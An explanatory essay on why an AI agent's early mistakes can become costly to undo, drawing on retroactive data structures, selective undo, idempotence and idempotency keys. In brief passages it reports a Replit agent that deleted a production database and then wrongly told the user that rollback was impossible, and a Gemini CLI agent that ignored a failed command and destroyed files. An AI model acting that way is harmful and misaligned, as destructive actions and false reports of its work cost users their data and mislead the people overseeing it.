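# Idempotent, Declarative and Loosely Coupled Environments and the Cost of Undoing AI Agents' Actions

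## What does it mean for undo costs to grow faster than the number of actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools that let it edit files, change database records, configure cloud servers or send e-mail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". An agent's trajectory is the sequence of actions it takes in one run, together with what it observes along the way. Most runs are short, but the long ones have become longer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By October 2026, the marketing company Monks was describing unsupervised runs of 36 to 48 hours in Digiday's *At S4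 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*.

The length of a run doesn't reliably indicate how much there would be to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, only two of which, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a much longer run, in which an agent orders stock for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent does very little in those weeks, but the manager and the supplier continue to act on what it did earlier.

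### Low stakes and late corrections

Undoing matters for safety because much safety work relies on people correcting a system after it has gone wrong. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. If a system behaves badly for a while in such a situation, its developers can use data on the bad behaviour to retrain it before anything irreversibly bad happens, so only its average behaviour over long periods matters.

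Christiano also states the condition as a formula. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions made before the developers can train the system on the results of an earlier one, and let T be the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves well throughout, on the order of ρk√T. This bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

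Undo costs affect both factors. For a reversible mistake, ρ is roughly the cost of reversing it immediately plus any harm it did in the meantime, since the definition assumes good behaviour from the next step onward. But in a two-day run, nobody reverses the mistake immediately. Christiano's k concerns retraining, but within a single run the delay between a mistake and its discovery plays a similar role. Mistakes that are easy to undo at first keep the stakes low only if they don't become much harder to undo before someone discovers them. Even then, Christiano does not call the situation safe, because it can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each beyond human understanding.

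The worry about AI agents is that undo costs grow faster than the number of actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, write that an early wrong action costs "the entire downstream trajectory it sets in motion". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that one early error compounds across many later dependent steps. The paper gives this premise as a reason for collecting long trajectories in programming, computer use and bioinformatics, not as a measurement of repair costs.

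Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make their claim about irreversible actions, and it is hard to dispute there. It would be a much stronger and more interesting claim if it also covered reversible actions, because then an agent could take only reversible steps and still leave behind a sequence that takes a lot of work to reverse. Research on automated planning is consistent with this possibility. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of further actions always restores the state from before it. The definition only guarantees that this sequence works from the state directly after the action, not from the different state the system is in ten steps later.

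The immediate undo cost of an action is the cost of undoing it right after the agent takes it, before anything depends on it. The later undo cost is the cost of undoing it at a later time while keeping the later work that is worth keeping. Undo costs are additive if undoing a set of actions later costs the sum of their immediate undo costs, and superadditive if it costs more than that sum. The unit can be money, working hours or tool calls, as long as it stays the same throughout.

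### Three things "undo" can mean

Much of the disagreement about agents comes from the word "undo", which can mean three things. It can mean returning everything to an earlier state, as when a company restores last night's backup. It can mean removing one action and keeping the later work, which is called selective undo. Or it can mean accepting that the action happened and offsetting the harm with a new one, such as a refund, which is called compensation.

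Restoring a state and undoing selectively look the same until someone else changes the same file. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent's tool edit small test files, let a second writer change some of them afterwards, and then tried three ways of recovering. One, putting back a saved copy of the whole file, restored the starting text exactly but erased the second writer's changes whenever there were any. Another, a merge that used the saved copy, kept those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict for someone to settle when the two edits overlapped. The files were synthetic and there were only 48 trials, so the results don't estimate how often recovery works in practice, but they show that one procedure can succeed at restoration and fail at selective undo on the same file.

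Selective undo can also fail for logical reasons. *Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025), a system that records changes to data as operations, tries to rewrite a later operation as though an earlier one had never happened. This often works, but it fails when, for instance, the earlier operation turned a single value into a list and the later one added an item to that list. The later operation depends on the earlier one because, without the list, there is nowhere to put the item.

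### Ten steps in an online shop

Suppose an agent sets up an online shop in ten steps, and undoing any step right after it is taken costs 1 unit. At step 1, the agent enters prices in dollars into a field that holds cents, so a 40-dollar lamp is offered for 40 cents. Suppose also that every step depends on all the earlier ones, and that repairing a dependent step costs 1 unit too. This is the worst possible arrangement, and few real shops would have this many dependencies.

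| Step | What the agent does | Cost to undo at once | Cost to remove alone after step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records the prices, in the wrong unit | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | Works out quantity discounts | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | Sets the order value above which delivery is free | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | Builds the product pages | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | Sets up the checkout and tests its totals | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | Sets payment limits from typical totals | 1 | 5 |
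| 7 | Plans stock from expected sales | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | Drafts quotes for customers who asked for one | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Sends customers the quotes | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Enters the expected income in the accounts | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 55 |

If the owner gives up on the shop, the agent can undo the steps in reverse order, from step 10 back to step 1. By the time the agent reaches each step, nothing depends on it any longer, so the step adds only its immediate undo cost and the total is 10. The undo cost is therefore additive, despite the dependence between the steps.

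If the owner wants to keep the shop but correct its prices, fixing the price table costs 1. The nine later steps all depend on the wrong prices, and repairing them costs 9. The total is 10, the same as dismantling the whole shop, for a mistake that would have cost 1 to undo at the time.

Let S be the set of actions to remove, and D(S) the set of later steps that depend on them and that the owner wants to keep. With both costs at 1, the later undo cost is |S| + |D(S)|, where |S| is the number of steps in S. The immediate undo costs add up to |S|. The cost is therefore additive when D(S) is empty, either because nothing depended on the removed steps or because the owner is discarding the dependent steps too.

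Counting the removal of each of the ten steps separately gives 10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1, which is 55 units of work. For n steps the total is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples it. Removing all ten steps together takes only 10 units. The total reaches 55 if the owner discovers the faults one at a time, oldest first, and repairs everything downstream after each discovery. For example, removing steps 1 and 2 together takes 2 units for the removals and 8 for the repairs, or 10 in all. Removing step 1, repairing the rest, and only then finding that step 2 was wrong too takes 10 + 9 = 19. Undo costs therefore grow faster than the number of actions only when the owner wants to keep the later work and the mistakes are discovered piecemeal.

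Undoing every step back to the bad one doesn't avoid the problem. *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) describes Undo/Redo, an early method for shared text editors that avoids conflicts by undoing operations in reverse order, and criticizes it for taking many steps. In the shop example, this would mean undoing ten steps and then redoing nine, for a total cost of 19 if redoing a step also costs 1.

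The undo cost depends heavily on the cost of repairing each dependent step. If r is the cost of one repair and d is the number of dependent steps to keep, removing one step costs 1 + rd. When r is 1 and d is 9, the cost is 10, as before. If a program can rebuild each of the nine dependents for a tenth of a unit, the cost is 1.9. That is still superadditive by the definition, but few owners would worry about it.

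Measurements of r and d for working agents are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. It notes that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks in which agents act on stored data, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. It gave a language model simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and changed the instructions partway through to contradict something the agent had already done. One method compensated for everything and started over, which discarded an average of 11.41 completed actions per run. The other went back only to just before the earliest conflicting action and discarded an average of 0.78. A second model judged the results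 about equal, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5.

That is a large saving, but the timing of the change explains much of it. In the one run that Zhai and colleagues describe step by step, the new instruction arrived right after the conflicting action, which was the last of the nine the agent had taken. Runs discarded an average of 0.78 actions, so most probably went the same way. The experiment therefore measured something close to the cost of undoing an action immediately. Their rule discards every step from the conflict onwards, so it would have discarded all nine if the conflict had been at step 1.

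### Lost information and outside reactions

Even the low-cost case, undoing all ten steps for 10, depends on conditions that can fail. Waghmare and Sufi list three for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without another person's help, and no one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

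The first condition fails if the agent typed its prices over an older list and kept no copy. Undoing step 1 then means reconstructing the list from invoices or memory, and the cost doesn't depend on how many steps followed. Data was also lost in a small accident with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which Vanlightly describes in *Remediation* based on a user's post that has since disappeared. The agent tried to create a folder, and when the command failed, it carried on as if it had worked. It then moved the user's files one after another to the nonexistent folder, and each move destroyed a file. Right after the failed command, creating the folder would have fixed the problem. By the end of the sequence, there was nothing left to move back. As in the shop, an early error became harder to undo, but here the cause was that later steps destroyed information. A saved copy would have kept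 the damage small.

The condition about outsiders fails at step 9. Undoing the quotes costs 1 only while the messages are still in an outgoing queue. Once a customer has read an offer of lamps at 40 cents and ordered fifty, the customer will still have the offer even if the agent reverses all ten steps in the right order. The owner can apologise or honour the price, but that is compensation and doesn't fully restore the earlier state. Adding up undo costs inside the shop's own systems leaves out these effects on the customer.

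### The environment's share of the blame

Many engineers would accept this arithmetic but say that an agent's mistakes become costly to undo because someone let it work in a badly built environment, where steps overwrite one another, nobody keeps old versions, and every part depends on the others. They would add that human administrators had the same trouble long before there were agents, and that the remedies already exist. Zhai and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that a better planner or model cannot lower the cost of undoing what an agent has already done, and that people have to change the tools instead, for instance by making actions reversible by default or by putting off irreversible ones until late in the work.

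Vanlightly draws remedies from databases and file systems: logs that record each operation before it takes effect, data that keeps its old versions, and backups that nobody can overwrite. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to ordinary scripts, which can write an "undo file" holding the original state or the exact inverse operation. Both pieces discuss a case from July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and the checkpoints around the agent kept the damage small by letting him recover his data.

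In the shop example, good engineering reduces r and d towards zero and always preserves the earlier state. It does this through several mechanisms, most of which are older than language models.

- An idempotent operation has the same effect on the state whether it runs once or many times, so a repair can run again without anyone first checking how far the last attempt got.
- In a declarative environment the owner states the wanted end state, and a program repeatedly compares it with the actual state and corrects the differences, which is called reconciliation.
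- With immutable infrastructure, operators replace a faulty server with a new copy and never alter it in place.
- A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state that an operator can restore as a whole, in one move, however many steps came after it.
- Event sourcing stores every change in a permanent log and computes the current state from that log, so that someone can correct an early entry and replay the rest. *Ultraverse* (2022), a system for databases, goes further and reruns only the operations that depend on the one it removes.
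- Loose coupling arranges components so that a change in one requires few or no changes in the others, which means that fewer of the nine later steps would need any repair at all.

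## When can an early operation be removed without redoing the later ones?

In the online shop, correcting one early step meant repairing all nine later ones, but that depended on what the steps were. If the agent had instead added 35 dollars too much to a running total of the day's sales, it could have subtracted 35 dollars at the end of the run and left the other entries alone. Computer scientists have a theory of when such shortcuts exist and how much work is needed without them.

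*Retroactive Data Structures*, by Demaine, Iacono and Langerman, sets out the theory. It was presented at a conference in 2004 and published as a longer article in 2007. A data structure is a way of storing data, together with the updates that change the data and the queries that look something up. Normally a new update takes effect in the present. A retroactive data structure also lets its user insert or delete an update at a past moment, and then produces the state that would have resulted from the changed history.

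One of their motivating examples is a customer who has two charge cards from the same company and pays the wrong account. The customer phones, and the company moves the payment. A month later the customer is charged a late fee on the bill that had seemed unpaid, and phones again to have it removed. The month after that, interest on the removed fee appears on the bill. The staff have to correct each consequence separately because the company's system cannot change where the payment originally went and recalculate everything that followed.

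A data structure is partially retroactive if its user can insert and delete past updates but can only query the present. It is fully retroactive if the user can also query the revised history at any past time. The card company could use partial retroactivity to find out what the customer owes today, but it would need full retroactivity to find out what last month's bill should have been.

Keeping old versions is a different and easier problem than removing an early operation. Programmers can make almost any data structure persistent, which means that every past version stays available, with little extra computation or memory. But changing an old version starts a separate branch, so the mistake remains in the present version.

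### Rolling back and replaying

Let m be the number of all updates in the history, and r the number of updates since the point where the user wants to change something. (This r is a count of updates, not the repair cost in the shop example.) The rollback method works for any data structure:

1. During normal operation, the program records the old value of everything that an update overwrites.
2. To change the past, it undoes the latest update from these records, then the one before it, and so on until it has undone all r.
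3. It inserts or deletes the operation in question.
4. It performs the r later updates again in their original order. Some of them may now have different effects, because they start from a different state.

Theorem 1 of the article bounds the time a retroactive change takes. If an ordinary operation takes at most T(n) time, where n is the number of elements stored, changing an update made r updates ago takes O(rT(n)) time, or at most a constant multiple of r times T(n). The record-keeping this requires slows ordinary operations by only a constant factor. Changing the latest update takes about as long as one operation, and changing one from 10,000 updates ago takes about 10,000 times as long.

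Rollback therefore redoes every later step, whether or not it depends on the changed one. As in the shop example, the total work of removing all m updates in separate passes grows quadratically with m.

### Operations that commute and have inverses

Suppose a sales total starts at 0 and four updates add 120, add 35, subtract 20 and add 60, leaving 195. The 35 was a mistake. Rollback undoes the last three updates, which returns the total to 120, then repeats the last two to reach 160. Subtracting 35 from 195 gives the same total in one operation.

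The shortcut works because every addition has an inverse and additions commute, so cancelling one now has the same result as cancelling it right after it was made. Demaine and colleagues prove that any data structure whose updates have both properties is partially retroactive with only constant-factor overhead. The undo cost is therefore the same whether the mistake is undone immediately or later, and undo costs are additive in the sense that the engineers' reply requires.

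This argument requires the operations both to have inverses and to commute. Setting the total to 160 is idempotent, but it has no inverse unless someone kept the old total. Doubling has an inverse but doesn't commute with addition. If the shop had doubled its total after the mistaken entry, the agent would have to subtract 70.

Even for a running sum, full retroactivity takes more time than partial retroactivity. The present total doesn't depend on the order of the updates, but the total at noon depends on which of them came before noon. Demaine and colleagues prove that correcting the present total takes constant time, while queries about the past need time that grows at least with the logarithm of n. They also give a general way to make a partially retroactive structure fully retroactive by keeping about √m versions of it from different points in the history, which multiplies the running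 time by roughly √m. *Nearly Optimal Separation Between Partially And Fully Retroactive Data Structures* (2018) shows that, if certain widely believed conjectures hold, some structures cannot do much better. An owner who wants to know which past decisions rested on a wrong figure may therefore need considerably more computation than one who only wants the right figure today.

### When nothing beats replaying

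Demaine and colleagues use a data structure with only two numbers, X and Y, to show that no general method improves on rollback. Both numbers start at 0, and an update can add a constant to either one or multiply Y by X. The history "add 3 to Y, multiply, add 5 to Y, multiply, add 7 to Y" leaves Y equal to 3X² + 5X + 7, which is 7 because X is 0. Inserting "add 2 to X" at the beginning changes Y to 29, and inserting "add 10 to X" instead changes it to 357.

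To find the present value of Y after such an insertion, the program must evaluate the polynomial at a new point. With n multiplications the polynomial has degree n, and the number of arithmetic operations needed to evaluate it is at least proportional to n, no matter how much the program computes in advance. Each ordinary update takes constant time, so an overhead proportional to r is unavoidable for this structure.

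That proof applies to idealized computers that handle numbers of any size in one step. For a more realistic model, in which each memory cell holds a limited number of bits, the original article proves only a weaker bound, proportional to the square root of r/log r. With a million updates, the weaker bound is on the order of a few hundred operations and the stronger one on the order of a million.

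Chung, Demaine and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Lower Bounds on Retroactive Data Structures* (2022). They describe problems for which any partially retroactive structure is slower than the ordinary one by a factor of m^(1−o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as m grows. Rollback is slower by at most a factor proportional to m, so it is nearly optimal in the worst case. The result holds if any one of three unproven but routinely used conjectures about how fast computers can solve particular problems is true. One is that deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero takes close to n² time.

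These results describe the worst case, for data structures that the researchers designed to be difficult. They do not imply that an agent's file system or customer database behaves like a polynomial, but they rule out a software layer that could efficiently remove early mistakes from any tool. Chung and colleagues point out that changes to the recent past remain feasible, since r is then small. For older changes, an efficient method has to rely on the particular operations that the tool offers.

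The bounds also count computing steps, which can be very fast. If a computer performs each update in a millisecond, replaying 10,000 of them takes ten seconds. At that speed, an owner could reasonably ignore a running time that grows in proportion to r.

### A queue in which every later result changes

An early operation can be easy to change even when many later ones depend on it. This is true of a priority queue, a list of numbered items from which users can remove only the one with the lowest number. For example, a repair desk might give lower numbers to more urgent jobs. Jobs 1 to 4 arrive in the morning, and four times during the day a technician takes the most urgent job on the list. In the evening, someone discovers that job 0 should have been on the list from the start.

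| History | First job taken | Second | Third | Fourth | Left in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 0 missing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none |
| Job 0 on the list | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Inserting job 0 changes the results of all four removals. The first now takes job 0 and leaves job 1, the second takes job 1 and leaves job 2, and so on. Yet the evening list gains only one item. Demaine and colleagues prove that this always happens, and that the extra item is the largest among the new item and all the items removed after the point of insertion. Here that is job 4, the largest of jobs 0 to 4.

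The program still has to find this item without replaying the day. It does so using bridges, which are moments when every item then in the queue is still in it now. Any item removed after the point of insertion must have entered the queue after the last bridge before that point, since otherwise it would still be there. The program therefore only needs to look at items that entered after that bridge and are no longer in the queue, and the largest of these is the item it is looking for. Storing the time when each item left the queue wouldn't help, because a single retroactive change can alter all of those times.

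To find the bridges, the program gives each update a weight: 0 for inserting an item that is still in the queue, +1 for inserting one that has since been removed, and −1 for a removal. The sum of the weights up to any moment is the number of items that were in the queue at that moment but are not in it now. A bridge is a moment when this sum is zero. Balanced search trees store the sums and the largest missing items, and each retroactive change alters only one item's weight.

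Searching such a tree takes time proportional to its height, so the whole update takes O(log m) time. For a million updates, a balanced binary tree has about 20 levels to search, whereas rollback might have to undo and redo all one million updates.

The polynomial and the queue both have long chains of dependence, but only the queue's chain has a combined effect with a short summary, which is that one item enters or leaves. For the shop, then, the number of dependent steps, d, doesn't determine the undo cost by itself. If nine product pages take their prices from one table, correcting the table may correct them all. But somebody has to find and build the summary separately for each kind of data, and for the priority queue that took original research.

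### Undo in editors and shared documents

Designers of shared text editors faced a similar problem in practice. If Alison types something, then Brian does, and Alison presses "undo", she expects to undo her own last change, not Brian's. According to *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns*, the earliest method of selective undo repeatedly swaps the unwanted operation with its successor until it is last in the history, then runs its inverse. Once the operation is last, undoing it takes the same work as it would have right after it was performed.

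In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix shows that removing an early operation takes some care even when two edits don't overlap. In a sentence with gaps after "Alison is" and "Brian is", Alison inserts "beautiful" after character 24, in Brian's gap. Brian then inserts "adorable" after character 10, in Alison's gap. Running the same commands unchanged in reverse order produces "Bbeautifulrian", because Brian's eight letters shift the rest of the sentence. To move Alison's command past Brian's, the editor has to translate its position to 32. The operations then commute, so the editor can delete "beautiful" from its present position.

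Some pairs of operations have no such translation. If one command inserts a character and the next deletes it, Dix sees no sensible way to reverse their order. He warns that database commands can also depend on order, even though they name a record rather than a position. "Set the salary of employee 573 to £17,000" seems independent of context, but if an earlier command changed an employee's number from 235 to 573, the order of the two commands matters.

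Running an operation's inverse can produce a state that never existed. Prakash and Knister's *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* gives the example of a circle with radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a later one sets it to 4. Undoing the doubling by halving the current radius gives 2, a size the circle never had. Edwards and Petricek define selective undo as producing what would have happened without the operation. By that definition the radius should stay at 4, because the later operation overwrote the doubling. Once the doubling is removed, undoing the later operation should restore the radius to 6 instead of 12. Prakash and Knister's system checks for conflicts and does not allow an operation to be undone while later ones that depend on it are still in place.

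Joyce, a system that O'Brien and Shapiro, in *Undo for anyone, anywhere, anytime*, described in 2004, was an attempt to handle the dependents too, across all the programs on a computer. Each program reports its actions to Joyce along with the relations between them, including which actions commute and which one caused another. When a user selects an action, Joyce collects everything that depends on it directly or through other actions, and calls this set the edit scope. It can then do one of two things:

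- Undo removes the selected action and its whole edit scope, either by compensating for each action in reverse causal order or by going back to a snapshot and replaying everything outside the scope.
- Fix replaces the selected action with a corrected one and runs its dependents again.

In the shop, undoing step 1 in this way would also undo the nine steps that depend on it. The owner wants a fix, which keeps those nine steps but has to redo them. Joyce rejects a fix if any dependent step fails when it runs again. It rejects either kind of edit if the scope includes something it cannot reverse, such as a cheque it has already printed and posted, or if the user lacks permission to alter one of the affected files.

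The work Joyce saves depends on the recorded relations being right. O'Brien and Shapiro argue that "only the application and the user know what actually depends on what", and they let users add missing links by hand. The system was still in testing when they wrote, and they report no measurements of edit scope size in ordinary work. If almost everything in a project depended on an early decision, the edit scope would include almost the whole project, and Joyce would save little work compared with rollback.

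### When the recovery can fail

In this theory, inverse operations always work on the first attempt, but a shopping agent can't count on that. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies actions that can have several outcomes and measures the cost of returning to the state before the action. In the paper's example, returning goods costs 10 and every other action costs 1.

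An agent places an order for the item in its cart and then needs to get back to the cart. If the goods haven't shipped, it can cancel, search for the item again and add it to the cart, at a cost of 3. If they have shipped, it has to return them first, and the cost is 12. The optimistic cost is the cost of the cheapest successful route under the action's least favourable outcome, so it is 12. The worst-case cost is the cost of the most expensive route the recovery plan could lead to. This has no finite limit, because adding the item can fail if it has just sold out, and the agent then has to search again, possibly many times. Putting an item in the cart, by contrast, never costs more than 1 to reverse.

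Recovery can have a low average cost even when its worst-case cost is unbounded. If each attempt to add the item succeeded half the time, the agent would need two attempts on average, and the average recovery cost would be 5 before shipping and 14 afterwards. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages because their models contain no probabilities. They suggest that an agent ask a person for approval before taking any action without an acceptable worst-case bound.

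They prove that some actions with guaranteed recovery have a finite worst-case cost, while recovery from the others can loop without limit. A yes-or-no definition of reversibility hides this difference. They also prove that separate recovery plans for different starting situations can be combined if the plans don't interfere with each other. The worst-case cost of the combined plan is the largest of the separate costs, not their sum. This doesn't show that undoing many actions has a low total cost, because the result covers a single action in alternative situations, only one of which occurs.

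Canonaco and colleagues then tested 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks and found a possible recovery for 900 of them. Recovery took at most two further actions for 383 of these, and for 506 it was certain eventually but had no upper limit on the number of actions. They showed that 158 actions were irreversible and could not classify the other 813. These proportions are weak evidence about agents in general, because 504 of the 506 unbounded cases came from one benchmark and a wider search might find bounded plans for some of the unbounded cases.

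All these figures are immediate undo costs, which exclude anything later steps add. They show that the cost of undoing each step in the shop, counted there as a single unit, may really be a range with no upper limit.

### Observers and judgement

At the repair desk, the corrected evening list correctly shows what would have happened, with job 4 on it and not job 0. But the technician has already finished job 4, and nobody has touched job 0. If the desk adopted the corrected list, the technician would repair one machine twice and leave the most urgent one broken. The sensible fix is to add job 0 to the list now. Retroactive data structures correct stored data, but they don't account for actions people took based on the data before it was corrected.

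*Advanced Data Structures*, a set of lecture notes by Demaine, Xu and colleagues (2012), describes a partial solution that extends the theory. This "nonoblivious" retroactivity puts queries on the timeline along with updates. After a change to the past, the data structure identifies the first query whose answer is now different. In the notes' example, a program queried a queue twice for its smallest number and got 2 and then 3. Inserting 2.5 at the beginning leaves the first answer at 2 but changes the second to 2.5, so the program has to rerun only from the second query onwards. It then replaces each update that followed from a wrong answer. To do this, the program must still be able to compute what it would have done with the right answer.

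When a person performs an operation, even its meaning can be unclear. Dix notes that a single action can be described as a click at certain coordinates, a press of the "delete" button, or the removal of characters 573 to 597, and that these descriptions may no longer refer to the same action once the context changes. He thinks the best description is probably the one the user had in mind, which no log records directly. In *Reflections on Undo*, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi distinguish undo as a system function from undo as a person's intention to recover a past situation. They cite experiments in which experienced Microsoft Word users had great difficulty predicting what undo would do in some contexts.

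Step 4 of the rollback method is the first to cause problems for a language-model agent. Theorem 1 assumes that the program can repeat each later update with about as much work as the first time, and that the recorded update is still the right one. At step 8 of the shop example, the agent read a customer's request, looked at the prices and drafted a quote. If the log contains only the finished text, replaying it restores the offer of a lamp for 40 cents. If the log contains the instruction to draft a quote, someone has to pay for the model to read and decide again, and the new quote may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the price.

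## Does making an action safe to repeat make it easy to undo?

Suppose an agent sends a shop's server the command "set the price to 10" and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the command took effect, but it can safely send it again, because the price will be 10 either way. If the command were "add 10 to the price", sending it twice might raise the price by 20.

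"Set the price to 10" is safer to repeat than "add 10", but harder to undo. An agent can undo "add 10" by subtracting 10, whatever the price was. To undo "set the price to 10", it needs a record of the old price, because the command turns 7, 12 and 40 alike into 10.

The same is true of idempotent operations in general. Let f be an idempotent operation, so that f(f(x)) = f(x) for every state x, and suppose that it has an inverse g, so that g(f(x)) = x for every x. Then:

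1. g(f(f(x))) = f(x), because g cancels the outer f.
2. g(f(f(x))) = g(f(x)) = x, because f(f(x)) is the same as f(x).

If an idempotent operation f has an inverse, applying the inverse to both sides of f(f(x)) = f(x) gives f(x) = x for every x, so f changes nothing. An operation that changes anything therefore cannot both be idempotent and have an inverse.

The proof assumes that g can use only the present state. An agent that saved the old price of 40 can still undo "set the price to 10" with "set the price to 40". That undo depends on the saved record, which idempotence does not create.

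### Relative and absolute changes

*On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2011) works out the algebra behind this for computer system settings. Burgess created CFEngine, an early tool for configuring large numbers of servers automatically. The paper represents a setting X as a column with entries X and 1, so that every change becomes a 2×2 matrix.

| Change | New value | Matrix, row by row | Inverse |
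|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, Δ(q) | X + q | (1, q), (0, 1) | Δ(−q) |
| Multiplicative, μ(q) | qX | (q, 0), (0, 1) | μ(1/q), unless q is 0 |
| Absolute, C(q) | q | (0, q), (0, 1) | none |

The relative changes form a group, so combining two of them gives another relative change, and each has an inverse. They also commute, so cancelling one late takes an agent no more work than cancelling it early. An absolute change multiplies the old value by zero and then adds q. Its matrix is singular and has no inverse, since reversing the change would require dividing by zero.

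Absolute changes to the same setting combine by the rule C(x)C(y) = C(x), where C(y) acts first, so the later change replaces the earlier one. When x and y are equal, the rule reduces to idempotence. When they differ, the order matters, so the changes don't commute.

Burgess and Couch compare the options for undoing an absolute change with the ways mathematicians handle division by zero. One option is to keep a stack of past values up to some depth. Another is to define an inverse by convention, for instance by making C its own inverse, but "undoing" the change that set the price to 10 would then set it to 10 again. They prefer to stop trying to go back and instead apply the current policy again, as reconciliation does.

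They accept the loss of the old value because relative changes can't always be reversed either. They distinguish a journal, which lists the changes someone made on purpose, from a history, which contains every state the system was in. Running the journal backwards restores the starting state only if every operation in it has an inverse and no change went unrecorded. Suppose an agent adds 10 to a price of 40, and an employee then cuts the price from 50 to 30 without recording it. If the agent now subtracts 10, the price becomes 20, which nobody chose. Setting it to 40 would at least give a known price, but it would discard the employee's cut.

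Keeping old values takes storage, and tools often keep few of them. According to CFEngine's *Rollout and Rollback* (2009), a handbook for the tool's users, CFEngine normally keeps one backup of each file it changes and overwrites that backup at the next change. An operator can restore the file after one bad edit, but a second edit erases the good version unless the operator had told CFEngine to keep time-stamped copies.

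Even a perfect record of the old value may not be enough to undo a change. In an example from Burgess and Couch, someone removes a firewall, a virus infects the system, and someone puts the firewall back, but the system still has the virus. They note that undoing the consequences would require control over everything they reached, which for a virus might be almost the entire Internet. The CFEngine handbook compares this to opening a submarine's door deep under water, where closing the door doesn't remove the water. CFEngine was promoting its own alternative to rollback, but the point still holds. Putting the firewall back takes one command however long it was off, but cleaning up can take more work the longer it was off.

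### What safe repetition prevents

Idempotence helps less directly, by making some undo commands safe to repeat. If the connection drops while an agent is restoring a saved price, the agent can send "set the price to 40" again, whereas repeating "subtract 10" could subtract 20. By the proof above, the inverse of an operation that changes something is never idempotent, because the inverse can itself be reversed. An agent that undoes relative changes therefore has to know which of its undo commands have already taken effect.

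Idempotence also prevents duplicates. Without it, if an agent sends "create an order" five times because the replies get lost, the supplier may have five orders. Someone has to find and cancel four of them, and by then each may have its own delivery and invoice. Adding up the immediate undo costs of only the actions the agent meant to take leaves out the duplicates.

### Idempotency keys

Some operations can't sensibly become absolute. A bank can't replace "add 500 dollars to Bob's account" with "set Bob's balance to 1,700 dollars", because other payments may arrive in between. Instead, the sender can attach an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended operation:

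1. Before sending the payment, the sender's program generates a key, usually a long random number, and saves it.
2. It sends the payment request together with the key.
3. The bank looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the bank makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the program sends the same request with the same key.
5. The bank finds the key, makes no second payment and returns the stored result.

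The payment is now idempotent only because the bank's state includes the list of keys as well as the balance. The proof still applies. Once the key is on the list, repeating the request changes nothing, so no inverse can work from the present state alone. Bob can refund the 500 dollars with a new payment under a new key. This restores the balance but leaves the old key on the list, so a delayed copy of the original request still does nothing.

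All of this depends on the sender using the same key for every request to make the same payment. An ordinary program can do this by saving the key before it sends the first request and reading it back after a crash.

### When the agent writes the request again

Agent software often saves checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring a checkpoint can duplicate a payment. An agent pays Bob 500 dollars under a random key and then crashes. Its software restores the last checkpoint, which dates from before the payment. The language model writes the request again with a different key, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Bob has now received 1,000 dollars, and each payment looks legitimate by itself.

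Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the language model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate keys. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The result shows that the failure can occur reliably, but it doesn't establish how often the failure occurs in practice, because there were few trials and the setup put the checkpoint just before the irreversible step.

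They attribute the failure to the way language models generate text. Even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, rounding differences in the hardware can change the words it produces. But a conventional program that drew a new random key after being restored would also pay twice. The software around the agent could avoid this failure by generating the key itself and storing it where a restore doesn't erase it.

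That fix is harder to apply when the model changes more than the key. The software must decide whether the new request is the old payment in different words or a separate payment made for another reason. It could compute the key from the text of the request, but according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, such a key may not match once the model has regenerated the request. A changed note to the recipient would be enough to prevent a match. This method would also treat two separate purchases as one if their requests had identical wording.

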